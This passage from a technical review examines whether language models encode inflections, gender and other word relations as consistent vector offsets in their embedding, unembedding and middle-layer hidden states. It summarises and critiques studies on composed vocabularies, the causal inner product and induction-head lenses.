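| Past tense | 600 | 71% | 81% | 2,900 | 9% | 29% |
| Verb forms in -ing | 200 | 83% | 93% | 3,200 | 17% | 34% |
| Comparatives | 30 | 40% | 83% | 400 | 3% | 36% |
| Capitalised words | 6,000 | 80% | 89% | 8,400 | 72% | 85% |
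| Derived words | 51 | 31% | 45% | 31,400 | 0% | 3% |

Among the inflections, plurals are closest to a constant offset, and most past tenses fit one too. The low score for comparatives comes from only 30 words, and not every model scored that low. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, got 87% of comparatives right at the embedding layer, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B got 47%.

Offsets mostly fail for derived words such as "walker" and "walkable", and the model often writes the base word instead. Reif and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned weaker linear structure for these relations, or that there may be too few examples for a good average, since derived words rarely have their own tokens. The table can't separate these two explanations, but older work gives some support to the second. *Joint Semantic Synthesis and Morphological Analysis of the Derived Word* (2017) predicted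 the vectors of derived words from those of their parts, using one fixed vector per word. With one set of vectors, adding the parts' vectors scored within 0.02 of a more complex method, and the choice of vectors mattered more than the method of combining them. So addition can capture derivation to some extent, even though it mostly fails in Llama 3's embedding table.

### Other languages

Llama 3 has few whole-word tokens outside English, so Reif and colleagues used ALLaM 7B for Arabic and EuroLLM 9B for German, Russian and Spanish. These are the embedding scores, first for words with a token and then for words without one:

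| Language | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Llama 3) | 89% / 35% | 56% / 4% | 76% / 16% |
| Arabic | 77% / 14% | 69% / 23% | 41% / 14% |
| German | – | 21% / 7% | 82% / 36% |
| Russian | 63% / 21% | 100% / 89% | 83% / 30% |
| Spanish | 76% / 46% | 79% / 60% | 67% / 35% |

The results for Russian adjectives look very strong, but they come from only 50 words with a token and 94 without. The Russian verb sample is too small to tell us much, with six words that have a token and ten that don't. The Spanish results come from hundreds or thousands of words in each category, and they generalise to words without a token better than the English results do. The offsets clearly fail for German adjectives, where the early layers raise the score only from 21% to 27%.

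Arabic often inflects a word by changing the vowels inside it, where English would add an ending. The 77% score for Arabic nouns therefore suggests that the vectors capture more than the addition of a few letters.

### What a correct reading proves

This test avoids the worst problem of the old analogy tests, which excluded the input word from the possible answers. If adding the plural vector to "cat" still gives "cat", this test counts that as a failure.

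But the words with their own tokens are not held-out examples, because the researchers score the same pairs that supplied the average. For plurals this hardly matters, because the average covers 800 pairs. It matters a lot for the suffix "-ic", where Llama 3 scored 100% on two words. With two pairs whose offsets are o₁ and o₂, the average is (o₁ + o₂)/2, and adding it to the first base word gives

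e(b₁) + (o₁ + o₂)/2 = e(w₁) + (o₂ − o₁)/2

The answer contains half of the correct offset, and the remaining error is only half the difference between the two offsets. The embedding score is 4% for "-ic" words without a token.

Words without a token of their own are a fairer test, since they have no vocabulary entry that could have contributed to the average offset. Plurals drop from 92% to 30% on these words, probably because the words are rarer and the model knows them less well. Llama 2 7B had no good vector at any layer for more than a fifth of the multi-token words that Kaplan and colleagues tested, and even a perfect plural vector would presumably fail on many such words. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because each pair contributes so little to the average. Having to write out several tokens can't fully explain it either, because the model does this for 72% of the capitalised words.

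Patchscopes is also a lenient test, because it records the model's output rather than the vector's position. Many vectors around the entry for "cats" may produce "cats", so the individual singular-to-plural offsets could differ quite a bit from their average and still pass. The average, as before, would be the same if every singular were paired with the wrong plural. The plural results support the weakest of the three claims about offsets, that the average is useful. Showing that the offsets themselves agree would require comparing them directly, for instance with the shuffled pairs that Fournier and colleagues used on word2vec.

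Even the "embedding" score depends on more than the embedding table, because the composed vector enters the prompt as an input and the whole network processes it before the model writes anything. The "early layers" score gives the network more help, because the hidden state has already been through some of the layers once and the model gets ten attempts. If the early layers can turn a rough approximation of "cats" into a good one, both scores will overstate how precise the offset is.

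### How early layers repair a rough vector

There is good evidence that language models can represent plurals and tenses as constant offsets, because they have to do something similar for every word made of several tokens. Those tokens may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues give the example of "northeastern", which is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

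To find out which part of Llama 2 7B does this, Kaplan and colleagues returned to artificially split words, this time splitting off the ending, as in "eat" and "ing". In 85% of cases, a hidden state at the ending matched the entry for the intact word. They then deleted the feedforward outputs that already resembled that entry. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but the success rate fell to 18%. Deleting the same number of feedforward outputs at random made little difference.

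The deletions also made the model's answers less accurate. With country names split in two, Llama 2 named the right capital 88% of the time. Random deletions lowered this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%. So the model uses the word that the feedforward blocks help to build. Misspellings go through a similar process. For about 40% of words with a typo, the hidden state around layer 15 matched the correctly spelled word.

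Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as retrieval from an "inner lexicon" stored in the feedforward blocks. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, disagree. They compared pairs of split words that share one piece. For example, Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the piece before it, which only attention can bring in. When the researchers copied the attention output in layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one, the result moved 53% of the way towards "poor". (They count layers from zero, so this is the second layer.)

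They also compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" when both are split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward block combines it with the current piece. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models they tested. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama 2, and five to ten in those that learn a vector for each absolute position.

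Busigin and Pinter argue against the lexicon by pointing out that the reconstruction changes smoothly. As they scaled the feedforward block's output from zero up to its normal strength, the cosine with the intact word's hidden state rose steadily from 0.78 to 0.95. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if the block did retrieve a stored vector, adding a growing multiple of that vector could also have a gradual effect. Varying the block's input would be a better way to look for a sudden change.

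Either account explains why a rough vector for "walked" might come out as "walked". In the early-layers test, the composed vector has no preceding word, so attention can add little and the feedforward blocks probably make most of the correction. This fits the rise in comparatives from 40% to 83%, although some of that rise may come from having ten attempts. Busigin and Pinter studied only words with their own token, so it is still unknown whether the same mechanism handles words like "walkable".

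Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 understood "advanced" when they split it into "ad" and "vanced", but not when they split it into "advance" and "d". In the second case, it treated "d" as the start of a new word and continued with "raft" or "iet". The model therefore does not seem to build words by grammar, and its past-tense vector is evidently different from the token for the past-tense ending.

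### Rare words settle late

Training helps explain why the early layers need to tolerate so much imprecision. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined 339 versions of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, saved at different points in training. For each version, it compared the distances between words in the embedding table with human similarity ratings and with grammatical categories such as noun and verb. The match peaked after only about 15% of training.

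After that point, the words that moved most were rare and often technical, and they moved closer to their own inflected forms. Training can only update an entry directly when its token appears in the text, so rare words take longer to settle and keep some trace of their random starting values. A model trained this way has many badly placed entries, which would make its layers more tolerant of small errors. It would also make composition harder for rare words, since the base word's vector is less reliable.

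Papadimitriou and Prince's distance measurements show that inflected forms cluster around their base words. A constant offset also requires the offsets of different word pairs to be parallel, and two words can move closer together without that happening.

Reif and colleagues found that composition worked better in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabulary, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, than in models with around 40,000, such as Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 9B. They conclude that a model with a larger vocabulary learns each form individually and relies less on shared offsets. That may be right, but larger vocabularies also contain more rare words, which may complicate the comparison, and the models differ in many other ways.

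### Running a whole model on composed words

To test whether a model can use composed words as well as read them back singly, Reif and colleagues removed about 10,000 inflected and capitalised forms from Llama 3's tables. The model had to compose these forms from base words and offset vectors, both as input and as output. They started with the average offsets, then trained these vectors to reproduce the original model's predictions. Each inflection still had a single vector, but it was no longer exactly the average. They did not remove derived words.

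In the version published at the 2026 ACL conference, Reif and colleagues also trained small adapter matrices in the last eight layers. The average score over their English benchmarks fell from 66.9 to 65.9. The largest loss was on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the score fell from 66.5 to 63.3. In the 2025 version, which had no adapters, the TriviaQA score had fallen by 8.3 points. The constant vectors therefore performed noticeably worse alone than with adapters.

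The output is the harder side for a mathematical reason. If u(walked) = u(walk) + v for every verb, the formula for next-token probabilities gives

log(P(walked) / P(walk)) = h · v

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the verb, so for a given final hidden state h, the model must favour the past tense to the same degree for all verbs. Suppose that after "I", "think" is more likely than "thought", but "went" is more likely than "go". Unlike an ordinary unembedding table, a composed one can't represent both preferences.

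Errors at the output also come too late for any layer to fix. In the 2025 version, Reif and colleagues restored the original tokens for words that had failed the early-layers test, which raised benchmark scores by 1.6 points on average. When they composed words only at the input, including the failed words made no difference. They attribute this to the layers correcting the errors.

Reif and colleagues also trained a small model of 124 million parameters with a composed vocabulary from the start, which cut the number of entries by about 42%. Its error, measured in bits per byte of text, rose from 1.08 to 1.09 in English and from 1.00 to 1.11 in Spanish. This model predicts the base word first and then the form given that word, so the probability it gives the past tense can vary by verb. The English result therefore shows that a model can work well without separate entries for inflected forms,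 but not whether those forms are constant offsets at the output.

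## Is there a single gender direction at the model's output, and how should its angles be measured?

A composed output table gives every past-tense offset the same direction and length, which is too rigid for real predictions. Park and colleagues require only that the offsets share a direction. For gender, they ask whether u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and the other offsets point the same way in the unembedding table. They also asked how such a direction could be used, which led them to a new way of measuring angles that other researchers have disputed.

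### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as any property of the next word that can change while everything else stays the same. Gender is one such concept, and the words in a counterfactual pair such as (king, queen) differ only in gender. They also assume that the word alone determines the concept's value, so "king" always counts as male.

Two concepts are causally separable if their values combine freely. Gender and language are separable, because English and French have words for all four combinations: king, queen, roi and reine. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

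Researchers had used "linear representation" in at least three senses: the offsets of such pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. At the model's output, Park and colleagues connect all three. The link to measurement takes one line. If the offset of every pair (a, b) is a positive multiple α of one vector v, then the formula for next-token probabilities gives

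log(P(b) / P(a)) = h · (u(b) − u(a)) = α (h · v)

The multiple α can differ from pair to pair, but h · v is the same readout for all of them.

Real offsets can only come close to this, because a model can't satisfy it exactly if, after the same text, it gives "king" a higher probability than "queen" but "witch" a higher probability than "wizard".

To change the output, one adds a second vector, s, to the hidden state. This changes log(P(b)/P(a)) by s · (u(b) − u(a)). To change only gender, s must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept separable from gender. In principle, one could find s by comparing the final hidden states for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". But this requires two texts whose predicted words differ only in gender, and such texts are hard to find. Park and colleagues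 therefore calculate s from v, which requires an inner product.

### Identical predictions, different angles

The output depends on hidden states and token vectors only through their dot products. Suppose we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every final hidden state by B, the inverse transpose of A. Then

(B h) · (A u(y)) = h · u(y)

for every token y, so every probability stays the same. Adding one constant vector to all the token vectors makes no difference either, because it raises all the scores by the same amount, which cancels out in the probabilities.

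Take four invented token vectors and the hidden state (1, 2). If A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), B changes the hidden state to (1, 1.5):

| Word | Token vector | Score | New token vector | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 2) | 3 |
| queen | (3, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 |
| roi | (2, 2) | 6 | (0, 4) | 6 |
| reine | (4, 2) | 8 | (2, 4) | 8 |

In the first version, the gender offset is (2, 0) and the language offset is (1, 1), so they are 45 degrees apart. In the second, the offsets are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular. The training objective depends only on the model's predictions, so it doesn't favor either angle.

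Parallel offsets stay parallel in both versions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a similar, more general theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. Cosines are much less stable. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) tested this on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by changing the network's internal coordinates without changing the function it computes. The more unevenly the transformation stretched the space, the more the cosines and nearest neighbours changed.

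Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has particular angles and that its starting values or training method may favour some over others. But they want researchers to show that the angles recur across training runs before attributing them to anything more general than one set of weights.

### The causal inner product

Since training doesn't determine the angles, Park and colleagues choose them based on meaning, on the principle that separable concepts should be perpendicular. They measure angles with an inner product of the form ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ M y, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. They call it a causal inner product if ⟨v, w⟩ = 0 whenever v and w are the directions of separable concepts.

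Finding M directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. Instead, Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a token at random, its value on one concept should tell us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for example, doesn't help much in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They prove that, under this assumption, the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix makes separable concepts perpendicular:

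M = Cov(u)⁻¹

The covariance matrix shows how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. In the example, the first entry has a variance of 1.25, the second has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.25. The inverse of this matrix, M, has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). For the gender offset g = (2, 0) and the language offset f = (1, 1), M f = (0, 4), so gᵀ M f = 0 and the two offsets are perpendicular under M.

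Another way to get the same angles is to whiten the token vectors (transform them so that every direction has variance 1) and then measure ordinary angles. The right-hand side of the table is already a whitened version of the left. Whitening can greatly change a space. In an experiment on images of digits, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* found variances from about 0.015 to 36.6 along the main axes. Making these variances equal stretches the narrowest axis about 49 times as much as the widest.

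The causal inner product also gives the vector to add to the hidden state, s = M v, which is (2, −2) for gender in the example. Adding it raises log(P(queen)/P(king)) by 4 and leaves log(P(roi)/P(king)) unchanged, because (2, −2) · (1, 1) = 0. Adding the plain offset (2, 0) would also raise the first log ratio by 4, but it would raise the second by 2, making the model more likely to switch to French.

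The result depends on which words the vocabulary contains. If we remove "reine", the only female word left is English, and the angle between gender and language falls from 90 degrees to 60. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no token vector of its own. The proof also requires as many mutually separable concepts as the vectors have entries, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B, and it isn't obvious that a language has so many.

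### What Llama 2's vocabulary shows

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most are BATS relations, four are pairs of languages, and one goes from a common word to a rarer synonym, such as "bad" to "terrible". Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which left 63 pairs for plurals and 47 for the past tense, but only 15 for capitals, 11 for gender, and 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

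For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs in the relation and used the causal inner product to measure how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. They did the same with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets of the real pairs extended clearly further than those of the random pairs. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, such as bus to seats.

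So Llama 2 has something like a single gender direction in its unembedding table, but the individual offsets may still differ a great deal from one another. Under the causal inner product, random differences have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4, along every direction, and a typical length of √(2 × 4,096), about 90. An offset of typical length that extended 20 units along the gender direction would be 14 standard deviations from the random average, yet its cosine with that direction would be only 0.22.

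Random pairs are also a weak baseline for capitals, because unlike Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs, they don't control for the general difference between countries and cities. This matters less for gender, where the difference between the two classes of words is what we want to find. The problem with colours is that some held-out pairs probably share their second word with pairs in the average, since twenty-one things can hardly all have different colours.

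Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under the causal inner product. Many of the exceptions made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did English-to-French and French-to-German. Capitalisation overlapped with all the language pairs except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules while German capitalises every noun.

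Surprisingly, ordinary cosines gave results similar to those of the causal inner product for Llama 2. But they showed the common-to-rare direction overlapping with many unrelated concepts, and they did not show the overlap between English-to-French and the other language pairs. The two measures differed much more in Gemma 2B, a 2024 Google model, where only the causal inner product gave a sensible pattern. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same table for input and output.

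They also checked their assumption about the vocabulary by computing s · u for all 32,000 tokens. For separable concepts, one concept's dot products were uncorrelated with the other's. But this repeats the previous test, because the correlation between two concepts' dot products equals the causal cosine between their directions.

### Reading and changing the next word

Park and colleagues tested the readout on languages instead of gender. They computed h · v for 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages, using the French-to-Spanish direction as v. The product was generally negative for the French passages and positive for the Spanish ones, as the theory predicts. Using the gender direction as v did not separate the two languages.

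For the interventions, they collected fifteen texts for which Llama 2's most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". They then added αs to the final hidden state, increasing α from 0 to 0.4. The gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the balance between "King" and "king". A capitalisation vector made "King" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the balance between "queen" and "king". A French-to-Spanish vector changed neither balance. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word at α = 0.2, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at α = 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen".

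Using fifteen texts adds less evidence than one might think. At the last layer, the change in log(P(queen)/P(king)) is

α s · (u(queen) − u(king))

which doesn't depend on the text. The experiment confirms that the calculated vector separates gender from capitalisation and language in the unembedding table. To learn whether the model relies on a gender direction while working out its prediction, one has to intervene in earlier layers.

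### Would random concepts be perpendicular too?

Being an animal, unlike being male, has no natural opposite, so there is no word to subtract from "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to such features. Park and colleagues estimate a vector for "animal" from the whitened token vectors of many animal words. All mammals are animals, so moving from animals in general to mammals shouldn't make a word any more of an animal. The theory therefore predicts that the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector. It also predicts that alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a pyramid. Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with over 900 concepts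 from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies, and report that the results fit.

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Nandi (2024) ran the same code on meaningless categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", and found the same right angles and polytopes. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024), reports them even in an untrained table of random numbers.

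They give two reasons. First, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma 2B and 0.016 for Llama 2 7B. Similarly, polytopes are easy to get because a random point in such a space almost never lies inside the shape formed by a few others.

Second, whitening pushes the token vectors towards being perpendicular. If the vectors had at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all of them perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test. Suppose that the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If their vectors are perpendicular with length 1, the average blegg is m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m · a = 1/3 and m · m = 1/3, so

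m · (a − m) = 0

The offset from blegg to lant is perpendicular to the vector for blegg, even though neither word means anything. This holds only approximately in real models, because they have far more tokens than dimensions.

The objection also weakens the earlier evidence from word pairs. If almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular after whitening, a right angle between gender and French is little evidence of what Llama 2 has learned. Some of the overlaps could also arise without learning, because verbs such as "accept" occur in several of the verb concepts. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, two concepts with the same base words and different second words would have a cosine of 0.5. But the objection doesn't explain why the offsets of held-out gender pairs line up with the average of the others, since offsets between random vectors wouldn't.

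Golechha and Nandi also tested emotions and found that words for joy lay around zero on the sadness axis, though they expected opposites to have negative values. In a comment under their post, Kiho Park replied that he had calculated a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for joy and sadness. This is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two aren't perpendicular. According to Golechha and Nandi, Park's team also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some texts make both words more likely, so their vectors needn't point in opposite directions. Golechha and Nandi still worry about what this means for steering a model from one emotion to its opposite.

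Park and colleagues also added three baselines to the hierarchy paper. In the first, they replaced "animal" with an unrelated category, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues consider this result trivial. If r is the vector of an unrelated category, r · mammal is close to zero, so r · (mammal − r) is about −|r|², and r and mammal − r could hardly have been at right angles.

In the second, they shuffled the token vectors among the words. The right angles remained, as expected from the blegg example, because the words for mammals were still a subset of the words for animals. In the third, they estimated the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" from separate sets of words. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is the best reply to the objection, since neither whitening nor shared words can explain the difference. But it supports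 only the claim about hierarchies, not the right angles between gender and other word-pair concepts, which need their own comparison with shuffled token vectors.

Yao and colleagues see the dispute as a question of which inner product supports the claim that the concepts are perpendicular. That makes the disagreement more precise, but choosing an inner product can't resolve it. Park and colleagues chose theirs because it should make separable concepts perpendicular, so finding right angles can't alone show that they chose correctly.

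### Beyond word pairs and the last layer

Word pairs also limit which concepts one can study. Golechha and colleagues note that no pair of single tokens differs only in truthfulness or sycophancy. A pair may also fit more than one concept. King and queen, for example, are playing cards as well as monarchs, and one of the fifteen intervention texts was "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the".

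Later work relaxes the requirement in different ways. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Nguyen and Leng that uses maximum likelihood estimation and finds linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the causal inner product but defines an attribute's direction as one that makes the attribute more probable when added.

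Park and colleagues' theory, including its extension to hierarchies, applies only to the final hidden state. A vector added before the last layer still has to pass through attention and feedforward blocks, so its effect on log(P(queen)/P(king)) can depend on the text, and the proofs no longer apply. It is also unclear which covariance matrix to invert there, because the token vectors in the unembedding table belong to the output. Park and colleagues leave the use of the causal inner product in the middle layers to future work.

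## Does word arithmetic work on the hidden states in the middle of the network?

Hidden states in the middle layers let researchers test word arithmetic on expressions that have no vocabulary entry of their own, such as "patrolling" or "New York City". But a hidden state contains much more than a word's meaning, and the other information can interfere with the arithmetic.

### Finding capitals with raw hidden states

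Feucht and colleagues, who put "She travelled to" before every city and country in Llama 2 7B, used other prefixes for other relations, such as "Did you talk to her" for family words and "Here is a random word in English:" for grammatical forms. With the resulting hidden states, they computed, for example,

h(Athens) − h(Greece) + h(China)

and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing. For capitals, the raw hidden states gave the right answer 47% of the time.

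Feucht and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information was getting in the way. The hidden state for "boat" may also reflect that the word is in lowercase, starts with "b" and looks like "coat". None of this helps to find a capital, but all of it affects which word is nearest. In these invented vectors, the first entry separates capitals from countries, the second separates China from Greece, and the third reflects spelling:

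| Word | Vector | Cosine with Athens − Greece + China | Cosine after shrinking the third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | (0, 2, 1) | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| Athens | (2, 2, −2) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| China | (0, −2, −1) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Beijing | (2, −2, 2) | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The arithmetic gives (2, −2, −4), and the nearest word is China. If we multiply the third entry of every vector by 0.1, the result becomes (2, −2, −0.4), and the nearest word is Beijing by a wide margin. The cosine between the two country-to-capital offsets also rises, from −0.38 to 0.96.

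Shrinking an entry is a simple case of multiplying every vector by a matrix L. Multiplying by L makes two offsets more alike when they differ mostly in directions that L shrinks. A matrix fitted to a list of countries and capitals might succeed only because of the fitting. Feucht and colleagues instead built theirs from the model's own weights.

### Heads that copy words and heads that copy tokens

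An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own matrices, that move information between positions in parallel. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Some heads, called induction heads, help the model repeat earlier text. If a text contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches "w" again, a token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. This also works for nonsense, but it helps little with translating a French word into English.

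In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a different kind, concept induction heads, which tend to attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning. To find these heads, they wrote prompts with a series of random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random tokens again. In a second version, they replaced everything before the repetition with unrelated tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token in the original prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second. Then they supplied the name's first token and measured whether its second token had become more likely. If so, the head had probably carried the whole name. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of names and measured the probability of the next token.

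Single heads have tiny effects. Llama 2's best concept induction head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and the next best scored about a tenth of that. The better evidence comes from disabling many heads at once, by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. Disabling the top concept induction heads made Llama 2 worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the top token induction heads stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating. When the researchers disabled 32 token induction heads and had the model repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, turning "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". The two abilities were less clearly separated in Pythia 6.9B, where disabling token induction heads also damaged translation.

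For word arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues used the top 80 heads of each kind. They took that number from a translation experiment in the earlier study and did not tune it on capitals or plurals. In that experiment, they copied the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, and the model wrote the word from the Spanish prompt in Chinese. This worked best with about 80 heads. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

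### Turning the heads into a filter

Each head has a value matrix V, which compresses a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and an output matrix O, which expands the result to 4,096 again. If a head attended only to a position with hidden state h, it would add O V h to the residual stream. The product O V therefore describes what the head passes on from a word. Feucht and colleagues add up these products for 80 heads:

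L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They call the result a "concept lens" if it comes from concept induction heads and a "token lens" if it comes from token induction heads. As a control, they also sum the products for all the heads in the model. They multiply each hidden state by L and then repeat the arithmetic.

The 80 heads are in different layers, so the model never applies this sum to a single hidden state. Researchers can use the sum to read the state, but it doesn't show that the model itself does word arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues speculate on their project page that feedforward blocks in later layers, which can turn a country into its capital, work on the vectors these heads produce.

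The lens also amounts to a choice of inner product, because

(L x) · (L y) = xᵀ (LᵀL) y

so comparing filtered vectors is the same as comparing the original ones with M = LᵀL. Park and colleagues' causal inner product has the same form, but here M depends on what selected heads copy instead of on the vocabulary.

### Meaning and spelling

The concept lens raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, about as high as Llama 2 scored when given five examples in a prompt. It also worked best for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". Adding up all the heads worked less well for both relations, so the choice of heads matters.

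The token lens did better on changes of spelling. For pairs like "code" and "coding", it reached around 80%, compared with around 30% for the raw hidden states. Choosing heads did not help with adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, where the sum over all heads did at least as well as either lens. The arithmetic failed for many of the other relations that Feucht and colleagues tried, including national parks and their states. It also failed for opposites, which no constant offset can represent.

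Noun plurals worked with both lenses. This makes sense because plurals such as "cows" differ from their singulars in meaning and usually have one extra letter. Verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only with the token lens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with the verb's meaning. For example, "she searches" and "they search" describe the same activity.

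The past tense fits this explanation less well. "Jumped" marks time in a way that "jumping" doesn't, yet Feucht's talk groups the past tense with the tasks that depend on how a word is written. Irregular forms would be a good test. Going from "mouse" to "mice" changes the meaning in the same way as going from "cow" to "cows", but changes the spelling differently. If the token lens fails on "mice" and the concept lens doesn't, the two lenses do separate meaning from spelling.

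### Do 256 dimensions contain the meaning of a word?

Both lenses shrink some directions much more than others, like the factor of 0.1 in the example, but neither discards any direction completely, so the concept lens does not isolate a small "semantic subspace". The product O V for one head has rank at most 128, meaning that its outputs fill at most 128 dimensions. But 80 heads could together fill up to 80 × 128 = 10,240 dimensions, more than the 4,096 available, and Feucht and colleagues found that both lenses have full rank.

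The researchers then kept only the 256 directions that each lens stretches most and set the rest to zero. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a sixteenth of the dimensions is enough for these tests. As Feucht notes, accuracy didn't improve either, so whatever interference remains isn't confined to the directions they removed.

This is weak evidence for a compact space of meanings. A relation with 23 word pairs involves at most 46 words, and 46 vectors span at most 46 dimensions, whatever they represent, so it isn't surprising that 256 well-chosen dimensions are enough to tell them apart. The sum over all heads also kept its accuracy when the researchers reduced it to 256 dimensions, though nobody selected those heads for meaning.

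### An easy search among few words

Feucht and colleagues looked for the nearest word only among the words in the same relation's dataset. With 46 candidates, a random guess is right about 2% of the time. Levy and Goldberg's test of word2vec searched nearly 190,000 words, including many that could compete with a correct answer. A list of countries and capitals leaves out words like "Shanghai" and "Chinese", which could be picked instead of "Beijing". The 80% accuracy is therefore not comparable with scores from the older tests, and it would probably be lower over Llama 2's whole vocabulary. The gain over the raw states is more meaningful because both were tested on the same candidates.

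The test is harder than the old ones in one respect, because it includes the input words among the possible answers. Many of the errors on present participles were input words.

Even so, the lens could improve accuracy without making the offsets much more consistent. In the invented example, it also raises the cosine between China and Beijing from 0.26 to 0.70. When the two vectors are this close, a rough shift from "country" to "capital" may be enough to pick out Beijing. Comparing correct pairs with shuffled ones, before and after filtering, would show how much each effect contributes. Feucht and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their experiment is stronger evidence that a middle-layer offset is useful than that individual offsets agree.

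### What people and language models answer

Most of these relations have one right answer, but many analogies that people find natural do not. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths asked 486 people to complete analogies such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" and collected about 30 answers to each question. They used word2vec and GloVe vectors to compare the parallelogram rule with a method that, much like Linzen's baseline, uses only similarity to the third word.

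When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, similarity to the third word ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The lead is small, but if people answer by completing parallelograms, a rule that ignores the relation should have no lead. The parallelogram rule did slightly better on the most common answer to each question, though the difference was not statistically significant.

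People completing an analogy in a hurry may just name something related to the third word. To avoid this, Peterson and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the two pairs' offsets predicted these ratings best for pairs like farmer and tractor. It failed for synonyms, for contrasts such as old and young, and for pairs such as harmony and discordant, where the second word describes what the first is not.

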